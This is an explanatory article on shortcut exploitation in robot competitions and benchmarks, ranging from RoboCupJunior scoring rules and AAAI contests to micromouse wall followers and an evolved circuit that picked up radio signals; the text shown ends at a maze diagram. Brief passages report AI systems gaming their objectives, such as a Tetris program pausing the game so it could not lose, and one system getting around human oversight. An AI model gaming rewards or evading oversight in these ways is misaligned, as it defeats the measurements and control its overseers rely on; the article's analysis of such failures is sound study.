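# Shortcut exploitation in robot competitions

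## What a robot trial measures and how a cue can replace the task

In a robot competition, organisers set several teams the same task under the same rules and rank their robots by score. Schools and universities run competitions for teaching, and research groups run them to compare methods. Researchers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring procedure. Many benchmarks run without hardware in a simulator, a program that computes how a robot and its surroundings would move. In all these settings, the intended task is the ability the organisers want to measure, such as finding a way through an unfamiliar building. The score can reflect only what the robot visibly does, and entrants sometimes use shortcut exploitation, which means producing the right visible behaviour by relying on something the organisers did not mean to test.

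### How behaviour becomes a score

Rescue Maze is a contest in RoboCupJunior, an international competition for students aged 14 to 19. Under the draft rules (RoboCupJunior, 2026), the arena consists of 30 cm square tiles, walls at least 15 cm high, ramps and stairs. Letters and coloured targets on the walls represent disaster victims. The robot has to explore without human help, find the victims, drop rescue kits beside them and, if it can, return to the start. Each team has eight minutes. A trial is a single scored attempt by one entrant in one arrangement of the arena. During the trial, a referee awards 5 to 30 points for each victim found, 10 for each ramp, and a bonus for returning to the start.

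A referee cannot see whether the robot's software has recognised a letter. RoboCupJunior therefore counts a victim as found when the robot stops within 15 cm of it and blinks a light for five seconds. A robot that did this without recognising the letter would earn the same points.

The rules for rescue kits leave a larger loophole. A "harmed" victim needs two kits, a "stable" one needs one and an "unharmed" one needs none, so the number of kits dropped should show that the robot has read the sign correctly. But the draft contains no deduction for dropping the wrong number, so a robot could drop two kits at every victim without reading the signs. The main obstacle would be the limit of eight kits per robot, which the organisers have lowered from twelve.

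### A lamp at the exit

In a hypothetical contest, a robot starts in the middle of a maze and must find its way out. Its score depends only on whether it gets out and how quickly. The organisers want to measure maze solving, which means exploring passages, remembering dead ends and choosing the next passage accordingly. A lamp happens to stand at the exit, perhaps because a camera crew needed it. The high white walls reflect its light into the inner passages, and the light grows dimmer with every turn away from the exit.

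In a maze with a lamp at the exit, one robot measures its distance to the walls, builds a map and backs out of dead ends. Another has a light sensor on each side and turns towards the brighter one. The brightest passage at each junction leads to the lamp, so the second robot takes the correct turn with no map or memory. Both robots get out and score full marks, though the lamp follower may be quicker because it never tries a dead end. Changing the starting point or the layout of the walls would not distinguish the two robots, as long as the lamp stays at the exit.

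Suppose an organiser moves the lamp into a dead end and changes nothing else. The mapping robot still gets out, but the lamp follower drives into the dead end and stays there. If the organiser switches the lamp off instead, the lamp follower has nothing to steer by and gets out only by accident. The light was a cue, meaning a signal or regularity that a robot can act on, whether or not the organisers intended it.

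Rats in a real maze seem to have done something similar. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes rats that appeared to find their way by subtle differences in wall colour, although rats have poor colour vision. They were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. The story comes from a personal communication, not a published experiment, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

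### Some terms for robot control

Open-loop control means carrying out a fixed sequence of movements, such as forward three tiles, left, forward two, with little or no use of sensors. Closed-loop control means choosing each movement based on current sensor readings. Many robots also use dead reckoning, which estimates position by adding up the robot's measured movements, so errors accumulate. A robot whose heading is wrong by two degrees will be about 10 cm off course after three metres, and a passage in Rescue Maze is only 28 cm wide.

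A policy is the rule that turns a robot's observations into actions. An engineer can write one by hand ("turn towards the brighter side"), or a computer can learn one from examples or rewards.

Closed-loop robots can exploit shortcuts too. Croxell, Mead and Weinberg (2006) had entered two university-level contests and helped to run others, and they found that reliable open-loop designs tended to win. In *Designing Robot Competitions That Promote AI Solutions*, they came close to treating closed-loop control as the cure for shortcuts, and urged organisers to favour it by hiding the arena's dimensions and placing objects at random. These measures would stop a robot that replays stored movements, but not the lamp follower, which reads its sensors continuously but uses them to track the lamp instead of what the task is meant to test.

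### Two conditions for a shortcut

The current use of "shortcut" in machine learning comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who applied it to decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. In their simplest demonstration, a small neural network (a program that learns its rule from examples) had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. It could have used shape, the number of white pixels, or location, since stars always appeared in one pair of corners and moons in the other. The network learned to use location. It did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but no better than chance when the locations changed.

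For robot trials, the idea comes down to two conditions. A way of scoring is a shortcut when:

- the robot's success depends on a cue that the organisers did not intend, so that changing the cue alone changes the result; and
- that cue would be missing, or would mislead, in the situations the test stands for.

The lamp follower meets both, provided that the contest stands for finding a way out of places that have no lamp at the exit.

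*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which concerns software that picks an algorithm for a given problem, describes a similar idea in terms of information. During training, the misleading part of the input carries information about the right answer that the proper part lacks, but in later use it carries none. In the maze, a robot often can't tell the correct turn from the walls it senses at a junction, but it can from the light. In a building without the lamp, light no longer helps it choose.

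The conditions must be kept separate because a robot can meet one without the other. A robot may carry a light sensor and ignore it, or it may follow the lamp in a place where the lamp never moves. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) shows the same separation mathematically. In its model, a learner could be drawn towards a cue without giving wrong answers. It failed only when the cue's correlation with the right answer fell below a threshold in the new situations, and it did worse than chance only when the correlation reversed. Moving the lamp to a dead end reverses the correlation, whereas switching the lamp off removes it. The model is deliberately minimal and provides little evidence of how often real systems fail.

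Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) observe in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that researchers still have no single formal definition of a shortcut. They find that the main candidates all describe a shortcut as easy to learn and as failing to solve the underlying task. Ease helps explain why entrants end up with shortcuts, but it need not be part of the definition, because a cue that took a team months to exploit would mislead the organisers just as badly.

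### Hard cases

A ship's pilot who enters a harbour at night by steering towards a lighthouse is not exploiting a shortcut. The pilot depends on the light, as the lamp follower does, but charts mark the lighthouse, the authorities keep it lit, and it will be there on the nights for which the pilot has trained, so the second condition for a shortcut fails. Steering by the lighthouse would become a shortcut if a navy used the same harbour to test navigation without lights and somebody forgot to switch the lighthouse off.

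A cue can be useful for prediction without causing the right answer, so causation alone can't settle such cases. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and bright nights. Neither causes the other, but both depend on the phase of the moon, so the relationship is stable and a forecaster could use it. Bell and Wang also surveyed 287 papers to see how researchers decide that a correlation is a bad one to rely on. In about 44% of the papers, researchers considered whether the correlation holds in new data, and in 36%, whether it is relevant to the task. They rarely specified which new data they meant.

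At the 2006 Beyond Botball contest, where robots had to clear foam balls and plush figures from a table, the winning team entered three robots whose only sensors were touch sensors. Croxell and colleagues describe how the robots drove forward until they hit a wall, turned about 90 degrees, ran into the next wall to straighten themselves and repeated the process. Their success depended on walls standing in known places. This was a shortcut if the contest was meant to represent robots coping with unfamiliar rooms, but not if it was an engineering game on a published table, where every match had the same walls. We can't tell which applies until the organisers state what the result should tell people about other places.

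Some shortcuts also break a written rule. RoboCupJunior bans "pre-mapping", which means giving the robot information about the field before the game, and disqualifies the robot for that round. A team that stored the layout would be breaking the rule and also taking a shortcut, since the contest is about exploring a place the robot does not know. The stored map would still be a shortcut if the rules did not forbid it, and the lamp follower's team has broken no rule. A team whose mentor secretly wrote the program has cheated, even if the robot can solve any maze.

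### Cheating, luck and economical engineering

Cheating is a matter of rules and honesty, so it is distinct from a shortcut, which affects what a score is evidence for. Some organisers forbid both. Hart, Moriarty and colleagues (2024), in *Rules & Regulations on the organization of the competition*, set out fair play for RoboCup@Home, a contest for household robots. They list cheating, such as pretending that a robot acts autonomously, separately from exploiting the rules, such as "not trying to solve the task but trying to score". Either can lead to negative points or disqualification. Referees applying the second item have to judge what a team was trying to do, which is difficult. The two conditions above do not involve intentions, and an organiser can check the first by moving the lamp.

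A robot can also succeed by luck. One that turns at random will sometimes leave the maze quickly, but its success depends on no cue and will not last over many trials. Repeating the trial therefore exposes a lucky robot, but not the lamp follower, which succeeds every time. Some ways of combining trials could even hide the shortcut. RoboCupJunior averages each team's results after dropping one or more of its worst rounds, which is a fair way to allow for faults such as a loose cable. If the organisers of the lamp contest did the same and moved the lamp in only one round, they would discard the score that revealed the shortcut.

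A robot can be simple without exploiting a shortcut. At a 2006 contest in sorting coloured cans, Croxell and colleagues entered a robot with sonar, a camera and an arm with five joints. Most finalists had five to twelve light sensors for following lines on the floor, and a large fixed claw that swept up a can without searching for its exact position. Following the lines was legitimate because they were part of the published course, and a wide claw that tolerates small errors in position is good engineering. The question is whether a design would still work after the changes that the contest is supposed to cover. Wall followers, which cross a maze by keeping to one wall without memory or a map, raised this question as early as the 1979 micromouse race.

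### Shortcuts that people choose and shortcuts that training finds

Human designers often take a shortcut knowingly. In Robo Pong, a 2003 student contest at Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, robots had to move ping-pong balls to the opponent's side of a sloping table. The organisers stressed the use of sensors, but teams correctly saw that the scoring rules let them fling balls over the top at random and leave gravity to carry them down. By the elimination rounds, nearly every entrant had changed its design to do this. A team can also take a shortcut without noticing. A team that practises with the lamp lit and keeps every change that improves the score may end up with a robot that depends on the lamp, while believing it has built a good maze solver.

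A learning system works by this kind of adjustment alone. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and an algorithm strengthens whatever earns reward. Geirhos and colleagues cite a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but instead learned to pause the game so that it could not lose. This is usually called reward hacking. It involves no deceit, because only the reward guided the program's learning. Learning from examples has the same weakness. In the star and moon pictures, nothing in the training set favoured shape over location, so training could not single out the rule the network's makers wanted.

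Researchers have since found the same thing in robots that learn from demonstrations. A vision-language-action model is a learned policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one on two tasks, each always filmed from its own camera position. When they gave the robot the instruction for one task but filmed from the other task's camera position, it did the other task, because it had learned to act on the camera position and ignore the instruction.

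Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, write the two possibilities as formulas. The intended policy is π(A | U, T), in which the action A depends on the relevant parts of the scene, U, and the instructed task, T. The shortcut policy is π(A | U, Z), in which an irrelevant cue Z replaces the instruction. As long as each task comes with its own cue, the two policies can produce the same behaviour. Swapping the cues distinguishes them, as moving the lamp distinguished the two robots in the maze.

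Gerigk and colleagues also compared several models trained on the same simulated demonstrations. Some relied heavily on the camera viewpoint, while two versions of a fairly small model, SmolVLA, did not rely on it at all. So a cue in the training data can lead to a shortcut but doesn't always. Referees can ask a student team how its robot works, as RoboCupJunior's do, but to find a shortcut in a learned policy, someone has to change the cue and watch what happens, or look for signs of the shortcut in the model's internal signals.

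## Beacons, lights and marked goals

A beacon is a device or marker that sends or reflects a signal a robot can use to tell where to go. The lamp at the exit of the hypothetical maze was an accidental beacon. Organisers and teams also put up beacons on purpose, often because the task would otherwise be too hard for the robots of the day. An intended beacon is not a shortcut, but it leaves the robot less to work out on its own, so a good score is evidence of less ability than the event's name may suggest.

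### How a signal replaces search

Suppose a robot has to find a pole in a hall full of boxes. Without a beacon, it has to cover the whole floor, tell the pole from the boxes, and keep track of its position to avoid searching the same corner twice. If the pole carries a transmitter, the robot can just steer as the lamp follower did, repeatedly turning towards the stronger reading.

The robot needs no map for this loop, because each new reading corrects any error in the last movement. It also doesn't need to recognise the goal, as long as nothing else in the hall sends the same signal. In open space, the strength of a signal from a small source falls with the square of the distance, so it is four times as strong at one metre as at two. The robot can use this to tell roughly when it is getting close.

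A robot needs very little hardware to seek light. The Robot Group's *Mobile Robotic Platform* (1996) describes a hobby robot with a base of painted pine shelving, three photocells, and feeler wires on three sides. It drove towards the brightest light it could detect. Such a robot would head for a sunny window as readily as for a lamp, since a plain photocell measures only how much light arrives.

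A robot that steers towards the strongest signal fails wherever an obstacle blocks it but not the signal. If a low wall stands between the robot and the goal, the robot pushes against the wall, because every way around it begins with a turn away from the signal. An organiser can therefore mark the goal and still test whether robots can get past obstacles.

### The infrared target of 1993

The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a contest of this kind at its 1993 conference in Washington. Twenty-two teams of about three people had 72 hours to build a small robot from Lego, motors, sensors and a controller board with 32 kilobytes of memory. In both events, the robots had one minute to cross a walled table to a target that sent out a modulated infrared signal. The organisers intended the robots to steer towards the signal and handed out receivers for it.

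"Modulated" means that the beacon flashed in a fixed, rapid pattern. A plain infrared sensor in a conference hall also picks up sunlight and hot lamps, which can easily be stronger than a small transmitter. But sunlight is nearly constant, and lamps on mains power flicker only 100 or 120 times a second, while an infrared transmitter can flash tens of thousands of times a second, as the ones in television remote controls do. The receiver's circuit passes on only changes at that rate, so a bright window doesn't affect the reading unless it overwhelms the sensor.

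One of the robots, Jack, used a simpler version of this idea to detect obstacles. It measured the infrared light with its own lamp off and then on, and subtracted the first reading from the second. For example, hypothetical readings of 800 and 830 would mean that something nearby was reflecting 30 units of the robot's own light. In a brighter hall the readings might be 900 and 930, but the difference would still be 30.

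Jack had three receivers for detecting the beacon. The front one had blinders and responded only to a signal from straight ahead, while the other two indicated which way to turn. The program alternated between spinning and driving. The robot spun until the front receiver picked up the beacon or two seconds had passed, then drove forward until it hit something, ran out of time or lost the signal. After a collision it backed up, turned a little and started again. The two-second limit mattered because the beacon could be out of range at the start of one event, and some rival robots spent their whole minute spinning to look for it.

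Because the target was marked, the main remaining difficulty was getting past walls. In the event Escape from the Office, a roll of the dice decided which side of each robot's starting area was open and which way the robot faced. The beacon stood about 30 cm above the table and the walls were only 9 cm high, so the signal could show where the target was but not how to get out.

The winner, Death Star 2000, used a second cue. The movable doors were covered in shiny metal, and the robot's team, from AT&T, found that its sensors could detect the metal from the starting position, so the robot could tell whether the direct way was closed. This was part of the task if the organisers chose the metal so that robots could sense the doors, but a shortcut if they chose it for some other reason and the contest represented offices with ordinary doors.

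In the other event, robots earned one point for touching a coffeepot first, one for starting the last touch, and one for moving the pot onto a picture of a cup. Jack kept backing up and hitting the pot again, which was a good way to earn the second point. In one round a hit happened to push the pot onto the picture. One of the builders thought most of the crowd believed this was deliberate.

### Ten poles that teams could mark

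A year earlier, in July 1992, AAAI had set a harder task at its first robot competition, in San Jose, and left the marking to the teams. Ten robots were ready to compete. The organisers wanted to encourage research on planning, learning and spatial reasoning for jobs such as delivering meals in hospitals and working at hazardous waste sites.

*CARMEL vs. Flakey* (Congdon, Huber and colleagues, 1993) describes the competition from the point of view of the two leading teams. The arena was an octagon about 21 metres across, with cardboard boxes as obstacles, and each of the three stages lasted 20 minutes. In the first stage, robots had to roam without hitting boxes or people. In the second, they had to find and visit ten poles. In the third, they had to visit three of the poles in an order given by the judges, with extra points for the fastest. The organisers hoped that robots would build a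 map in the second stage and use it in the third.

The poles were plastic drainpipes 2.4 metres tall. It is hard to tell a pole from a box with sonar, which measures distances by echoes, so the organisers let each team attach whatever markers suited its sensors. Teams used bar codes, coloured rings, reflective tape and infrared beacons.

CARMEL, the University of Michigan's robot, had a camera on a rotating tower, and its team put striped tags on the poles. Its software worked out the direction of each tag and, because the tags were a known size, used how large each one looked to work out its distance. CARMEL estimated its own position by dead reckoning. When the errors had grown, it sighted the tags on three poles it had already found and calculated its true position from them. It visited all ten poles in less than ten minutes.

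Flakey, from the research institute SRI International, identified the poles by their shape. It picked out likely poles by sonar, then drove closer and checked each one by projecting a stripe of light and viewing it with a camera. This took longer, and Flakey found eight poles in the full 20 minutes.

| Robot | How it recognised a pole | Poles found |
|---|---|---|
| CARMEL | Striped tags, read by camera from a distance | 10, in under 10 minutes |
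| Flakey | Shape, by sonar and then a stripe of light | 8 |
| Scarecrow | Electrical contact with steel wool on the pole | 7 |
| TJ | Infrared rangefinder and camera, with a broken converter | 3 |
| Huey | Shape, by sonar alone | 0 |

If the organisers had removed the tags from the poles before the second stage, CARMEL and Scarecrow could not have recognised any poles, while Flakey would probably have done about as well as it did. Using the tags was not a shortcut, because the organisers had invited teams to use them. But the robots were doing partly different tasks, so CARMEL's lead over Flakey is poor evidence that it was better at recognising objects.

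### Scarecrow's random search

Scarecrow took the use of markers furthest. David Miller built it with his five-year-old son, Jacob Milstein. The makers' page, KISS Institute's *Scarecrow*, says the robot cost about $300 and took about two weeks to build, and estimates that the robots in the contest cost $150,000 on average. Scarecrow had no electronic computer. Switches and relays did all the computing, and a spring drove the part that tracked the current step in the program.

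Scarecrow stood about 1.2 metres tall, with a ring of metal contacts at the top. Miller and Milstein had fitted each pole with a ring of steel wool at the same height. When the robot brushed against a pole in the right way, the steel wool closed an electrical circuit that registered the pole. The robot detected boxes by bumping into them. It had no map and no system for covering the floor, and it set off in another direction after each collision, so its path was close to random. It found the first four poles in five minutes and three more in the remaining fifteen.

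Random search should slow down like this. Mathematicians call it the coupon collector's problem, after people who try to complete a set of cards by buying packets with one random card in each. Assume that whenever Scarecrow touches a pole, it is equally likely to be any of the ten. The first touch always finds a new pole. Once the robot has found *i* poles, the chance that the next touch finds a new one is (10 − *i*)/10, so the next new pole takes 10/(10 − *i*) touches on average. The expected number of touches for four different poles is

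10/10 + 10/9 + 10/8 + 10/7 ≈ 4.8.

At 4.8 touches every five minutes, Scarecrow would make about 19 in 20 minutes. The chance that all of them miss a particular pole is 0.9¹⁹·² ≈ 0.132, so the expected number of poles found is 10 × (1 − 0.132) ≈ 8.7, compared with the actual number of seven.

This gap is not surprising. Even if the model were right, a robot making 19 touches would find seven poles or fewer about one time in ten. The rate estimate also rests on only four finds. The model is probably too favourable as well, because a pole behind boxes is harder to reach than one in the open, and a robot that has just left a pole is more likely than average to meet it or its neighbours again.

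By the same calculation, Scarecrow appears to have been lucky in the third stage. To visit three poles in a set order, a random searcher needs an average of ten touches for each, or 30 in all, which would take about half an hour. In the model, it has roughly a 30% chance of finishing within the 20-minute limit. Scarecrow finished faster than Flakey, which had a map and took around 11 minutes. CARMEL took just over three minutes. One run per robot was too few to show how much better searching with a map is than searching at random.

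Moving at random can still be a sensible design. Doty and Harrison (1993) tested several ways for a small robot to cover a room. In their limited experiments, the best method was a random walk in which the robot had a 5% chance of following a wall each time it met an obstacle.

Scarecrow's search also depended less on the layout than its rivals' did. If someone had moved the poles between the second and third stages, every stored map would have been wrong, but Scarecrow would have done no worse. It did need the steel wool and an arena small enough for it to find the poles by chance. The rules allowed the steel wool, and the arena's size was part of the course, so it is hard to call Scarecrow's method a shortcut. The method would still have been of little use at a hazardous waste site, where nobody can go in beforehand and label what the robot has to find.

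### The program or the performance

According to KISS Institute, Scarecrow was meant to show that "for specialized problems there is usually a cheaper, simpler way". Miller argued more broadly that elaborate sensors produce data that need processing, which requires computers that use power and slow the robot down. He therefore advised designers to ask whether a robot's goal was to build a map and use it to reach the office next door, or just to get there.

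This argument is good for a hospital that wants its meals delivered. If steel wool on the doors works, the hospital has no reason to pay for a camera. The argument is weaker for a research competition, whose organisers wanted to learn which methods would also work elsewhere. They deliberately included the map in the task, but could score it only by counting visits to poles.

The judges disagreed about how to deal with this. Before each run, the team explained its approach so that the judges could take it into account in the scoring. Martha Pollack, who judged the second stage, recalled that the biggest controversy was whether judging should be "purely observational" or should reward or penalise a robot for the kind of program the judges thought it was running. The judges also discussed what counted as classifying an object, since some robots identified a pole from across the arena and then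 drove to it, while Scarecrow identified a pole only by running into it.

If the judges had scored the program, they could have marked Scarecrow down for wandering about. But they would have had to assess complicated software from a short briefing, and their own theories of intelligence would have influenced the score. Scoring only performance avoids this, but judges then can't tell a good map from lucky wandering unless the trials reveal the difference. The judges would have learned more about the programs from ten poles in a larger arena, or from several runs with different orders, than they did from the briefings.

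KISS Institute puts Scarecrow fourth out of ten overall and lists six teams that it beat, which leaves only Michigan, SRI and Carnegie Mellon University ahead of it. Congdon and colleagues confirm the top two places, with CARMEL first and Flakey second on the combined scores of the second and third stages. Scarecrow's results in the individual stages are consistent with fourth place. It came fifth in the second stage. In the third, it was a close second to IBM's TJ among the robots that ran in the morning, and it was faster than both Flakey and Carnegie Mellon's robot. It came sixth in the first stage, which had a separate prize, because it detected people by crashing into them. The organisers also gave its builders a prize for innovative design.

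Scarecrow placed fourth partly because several of the robots it beat had broken down. Chicago withdrew from the last two stages after its vision board and then the replacement burned out. MITRE's robot missed the second stage because of hardware problems, and TJ ran that stage with a faulty converter. Georgia Tech's robot was in second place after two stages but faltered in the third, probably because radio interference cut it off from its computer. The hall was full of wireless microphones and two-way radios, but they could not interfere with Scarecrow, which had no radio. Its simplicity was an advantage here, but we can learn little from that about exploring or mapping.

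The winner, CARMEL, also needed some leniency. On its first attempt at the third stage, a team member entered the wrong command, and on the second the robot became disoriented. It completed the course on the third attempt. The original rules did not provide for repeated attempts, but the judges had agreed to allow them for everyone.

Stray light also affected a robot in 1992, but it hindered the robot instead of guiding it. Flakey did not need markers on the poles, but Congdon and colleagues report that the hall's bright mercury-vapour lamps interfered with its light-stripe sensor, so the lamps ran at half power during its runs in the second and third stages.

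In 1993, AAAI's main robot competition gave teams less freedom to adapt the goal to their sensors. In one of its three tasks, the robot had to find a coffeepot marked with a black-and-white X, starting from an unknown position with a crude map that omitted some doors. Bar codes identified only some of the other doors.

### A beacon that ran ahead

A person acted as the beacon in the robot half-marathon held in Beijing's E-Town district in April 2025. Twenty-one humanoid robots started the 21.1 km course, on a separate track from about 12,000 human runners. Tiangong Ultra, which the research institute X-Humanoid had built for the race, won in 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. Fortune's *China’s first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025), a Bloomberg report, says that an instructor ran ahead of the robot with a signalling device on his lower back so that it could mimic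 his movements.

A fixed beacon at the finish would have been useless here, even with unlimited range, because the straight line to it would soon have led the robot off the road. The runner's beacon avoids this problem because it is only a few metres ahead, and he has just covered the ground in between, so it is almost certainly clear. He chooses the route, goes around obstacles and sets the pace, while the robot has to keep its balance and stay behind him. If he turned into the wrong street, a robot that relied on the signal alone would follow.

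Reports differ on how much autonomy the organisers required. Wei (2025), in *A new race of robots* in *Beijing Review*, writes that the event required "top-level autonomous navigation". Yet the caption to one of Wei's photographs describes Tiangong Ultra as running under the guidance of a team member. According to Fortune, most of the other robots had operators who ran alongside and controlled them with joysticks, and some robots were on leashes. Enforcing a rule on autonomous navigation would have excluded most of the field, so either there was no such rule or the organisers did not apply it. They did accept a human guide, since they gave first place to a robot that had one.

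The other conditions were fairly loose. Fortune reports that a robot had to look humanoid and run on two legs. Teams could change batteries and send in substitute robots during the race, with a time penalty for each substitute. A robot from Noetix Robotics crossed the line third but dropped to fourth because its team had used three substitutes. Fortune counts four robots that finished within the four-hour limit, while Wei counts six teams that completed the course. Both would be right if two of the six finished late.

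Whether Tiangong Ultra's guide was a shortcut depends on what the race was meant to measure. X-Humanoid's chief technology officer, Tang Jian, called it an extreme test of "resilience and stability". The guide is no problem for that purpose, because the robot still had to run for more than two and a half hours, during which it fell once and used three batteries. Following a runner also leaves more to the robot's own control than a joystick does. But if the race was a test of autonomous navigation, as Wei's description suggests, the guide did the navigating. The result is therefore good evidence about the robot's legs, motors and balance, but almost no evidence about whether a humanoid robot could find its way through a city.

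### A signal that nobody installed

A system can come to depend on an unintended beacon. The best-documented example comes from electronics, not from a robot contest. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes experiments in which a computer designed circuits by artificial evolution. The computer generated circuits at random, built each one on a board with ten transistors and a grid of programmable switches, and measured and scored its output. It then combined and altered the best circuits to produce the next generation.

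The aim was an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second (25 kHz). Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, and Layzell wanted to see whether evolution could manage without one. For outputs above 60 cycles a second, the score was

fitness = *a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|).

Here *a* is the strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency over 20 samples, *f*min and *f*max are the lowest and highest frequencies in those samples, *f*target is the desired frequency, and *k* is a constant. The second part of the formula is largest when the frequency is steady and on target. The first part rewards any strong output, even noise. Layzell included it because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so in early tests that rewarded only oscillation, evolution had no starting point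 to improve.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits scored highly without oscillating stably. They seem to have amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory. Each measurement lasted only two milliseconds, and the amplified signal was steady enough over that time to score well. When the experimenters viewed the output on an oscilloscope, they saw a weak signal with a rapidly changing frequency.

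To receive radio, a circuit needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The evolved circuits got both from printed tracks on the test board that were connected to an open switch. When the experimenters brought a hand close to the circuits, the output voltage of many of them rose, which confirmed that they had such a sensitive input.

This case meets both conditions for a shortcut. The high score depended on a signal the experimenters had not intended to provide, and the signal would be missing wherever there were no computers nearby. The beacons in the robot contests showed a robot where to go, but the robot still had to get there, whereas the radio signal supplied the output the experimenters were measuring.

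Other circuits in the same laboratory came to depend on the test equipment. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because they used it as a path to ground. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They probably depended on some starting condition, such as a leftover electric charge, that the unplugging had disturbed. When the experimenters loaded a circuit onto the board again, it worked with the iron on or off, and failed only when they set the switches in a different order.

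Bird and Layzell regarded the radio mainly as a success. Evolution had produced a new kind of sensor, which they argued would be practically impossible in a simulator, where a circuit can respond only to signals that someone thought to program. The result is also a warning to contest organisers, who are unlikely to be able to list every cue in a real arena.

Engineers rarely evolve circuits in this way today, but systems that learn from a score still behave similarly. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of unexpected solutions across machine learning, most of them newly documented and told by the scientists involved. In one, a system got around human oversight in a task that involved handling physical objects. Dharna and colleagues conclude that such behaviour is common in modern AI and not peculiar to evolutionary methods.

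## Fixed courses, wall following and stored maps

A beacon directs a robot during the trial, but on a predictable course the team can program the directions beforehand, leaving the robot little to perceive or decide. If a block always stands two metres ahead of the start and one metre to the left, a robot can collect it by driving two metres, turning left, driving one metre and closing its claw. It would make the same movements if the block were missing.

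Errors build up over such stored movements, but a robot can correct them by using a fixed wall. When a robot with a flat front pushes against a wall until both front corners touch, it ends up facing the wall squarely, even if it arrived at an angle. The next movement starts at a known distance from the wall and with a known heading. This works only if the wall's position matches the one used in the program.

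A team can also exploit a course without knowing its exact layout, by relying on a feature that all likely layouts share. In the first micromouse contest, for example, the exit was always in the outer wall.

### The Amazing Micro-Mouse Maze Contest

The magazine IEEE Spectrum announced this contest in May 1977. Entrants had to build a small, self-contained robot, or "mouse", that could get through an unfamiliar maze. *The amazing micromice* (1979), Roger Allan's report on the final for the magazine, describes the goal as a "thinking mouse" that would solve the maze and avoid its earlier mistakes on later runs. The magazine received more than 6,000 entries, but only 15 mice competed in the final in New York in June 1979.

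Each mouse had three runs so that it could learn. Art Boland, Ron Dilbeck and Phil Stover, whose team mostly worked at Battelle Northwest Laboratories, built a mouse that used the runs as the organisers intended. It chose its path at random on the first run, tried new paths on the second, and calculated the best route for the third. A *Science* article reprinted in Robots and Systems' *Micromouse* (2014) reports that it was the fastest mouse at the first trial in June 1978, with a time of 51.4 seconds. The only other mouse to finish followed the left wall and took more than four and a half minutes. Its builder, James Hamblen, guessed that he had worked on it for about 1,000 hours, twice as long as Boland estimated for his team.

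Wall following looked much better at the third trial, in Los Angeles. Harvey Wallbanger, built by a team from Hewlett-Packard, had no memory and no computer. A small motor-driven wheel on its side kept it against the right wall, and two switches registered contact. It got through the maze in 41 seconds on its first run. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The battle of the wall huggers* (1979), Boland's team, which already had the cleverest mouse in the contest, Moonlight Special, then decided to build a wall follower as well.

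Their wall follower, Moonlight Flash, won the $1,000 grand prize with a first run of 30.04 seconds, compared with 41.68 seconds for Harvey Wallbanger. It used its microprocessor to drive well rather than to learn the maze. Optical sensors on long arms sensed the maze ahead, so the mouse could round corners without touching the walls or slowing down.

Boland explained that the hard part of building an intelligent mouse was control. A map is useless to a mouse that cannot repeat its movements accurately, so the team added learning only once its control software was good enough. Allan describes a mouse with this problem, Cattywampus, which had a sophisticated exploring program but no control over its speed. It sped down the opening straight, hit the wall at the end and got stuck.

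A basic wall follower avoids most of this difficulty. Two Canadian mice, Dudley and Mushka, each used about $50 of parts. Each veered right until a switch touched the wall, backed one wheel for a few milliseconds to swing away, then veered right again. Where the wall turned right, the mouse followed. If the front switch hit a wall, the wheels turned in opposite directions long enough to make a quarter turn left. The mice's builders had planned a learning program but ran out of time. Both mice got through on their last run, and Mushka even won the runner-up prize for smart mice.

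Four of the six mice that solved the maze in the final were wall followers. The other two, Moonlight Special and its faster successor Moonlight Express, mapped the maze and then took the shortest route, which was 8 metres long. The route along the right wall was 15.83 metres, and the route along the left wall was 30.05 metres.

Moonlight Flash therefore averaged about 53 cm per second. Moonlight Special had a top speed of 20 cm per second, so even the shortest route would have taken it at least 39 seconds. Moonlight Express could travel at 52 cm per second, but New Scientist reported that it took about 100 seconds on its first run and just over 30 on its third. It had halved the distance but still did not beat the wall follower.

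The scoring also favoured wall followers. The grand prize went to the fastest first run, when a learning mouse has no stored map to use. Comparing runs would have shown which mice had learned. Moonlight Flash's three times barely changed (30.04, 30.62 and 29.78 seconds), while Moonlight Express cut its time by about two thirds.

Luck also helped the wall followers. IEEE Spectrum reported that the maze happened to favour the right-hand wall, and that all the wall followers in the final happened to follow that wall. In a mirror image of the maze, Moonlight Flash would have needed about 57 seconds at the same average speed, which is still quicker than Moonlight Express's first run but much slower than its third.

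Accounts of the final differ on who won. New Scientist named Moonlight Express the winner and wrote that the judges had ruled the fastest wall follower ineligible for the $1,000. IEEE Spectrum reported three months later that Moonlight Flash had won the money, and gave its times to a hundredth of a second. Birmingham City University's *Engineering news and events* also names Moonlight Flash as the winner. IEEE Spectrum's account is the better one to follow, since it ran the contest.

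Sources also differ on the size of the maze. *History*, by the British micromouse society UKMARS, gives it as 10 feet square, and the web article *Moonlight Special* gives it as 8 feet. Wayne Caplinger of Edinburgh University wrote in 1980 that it had 13 squares along each side. If each square measured 7 inches including its wall, as in the later European mazes, the maze was a little over seven and a half feet across, so 8 feet is probably right.

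### Why following one wall works

When the entrance and exit are both in the outer wall, a robot that follows one wall will always get out. For example, in a maze of nine squares, the robot enters square 1 from below and has to leave through the gap above square 9.

```
+---+---+   +
| 7 | 8   9 |
+   +---+   +
| 4   5   6 |
+---+   +---+
| 1   2   3 |
+   +---+---+
```

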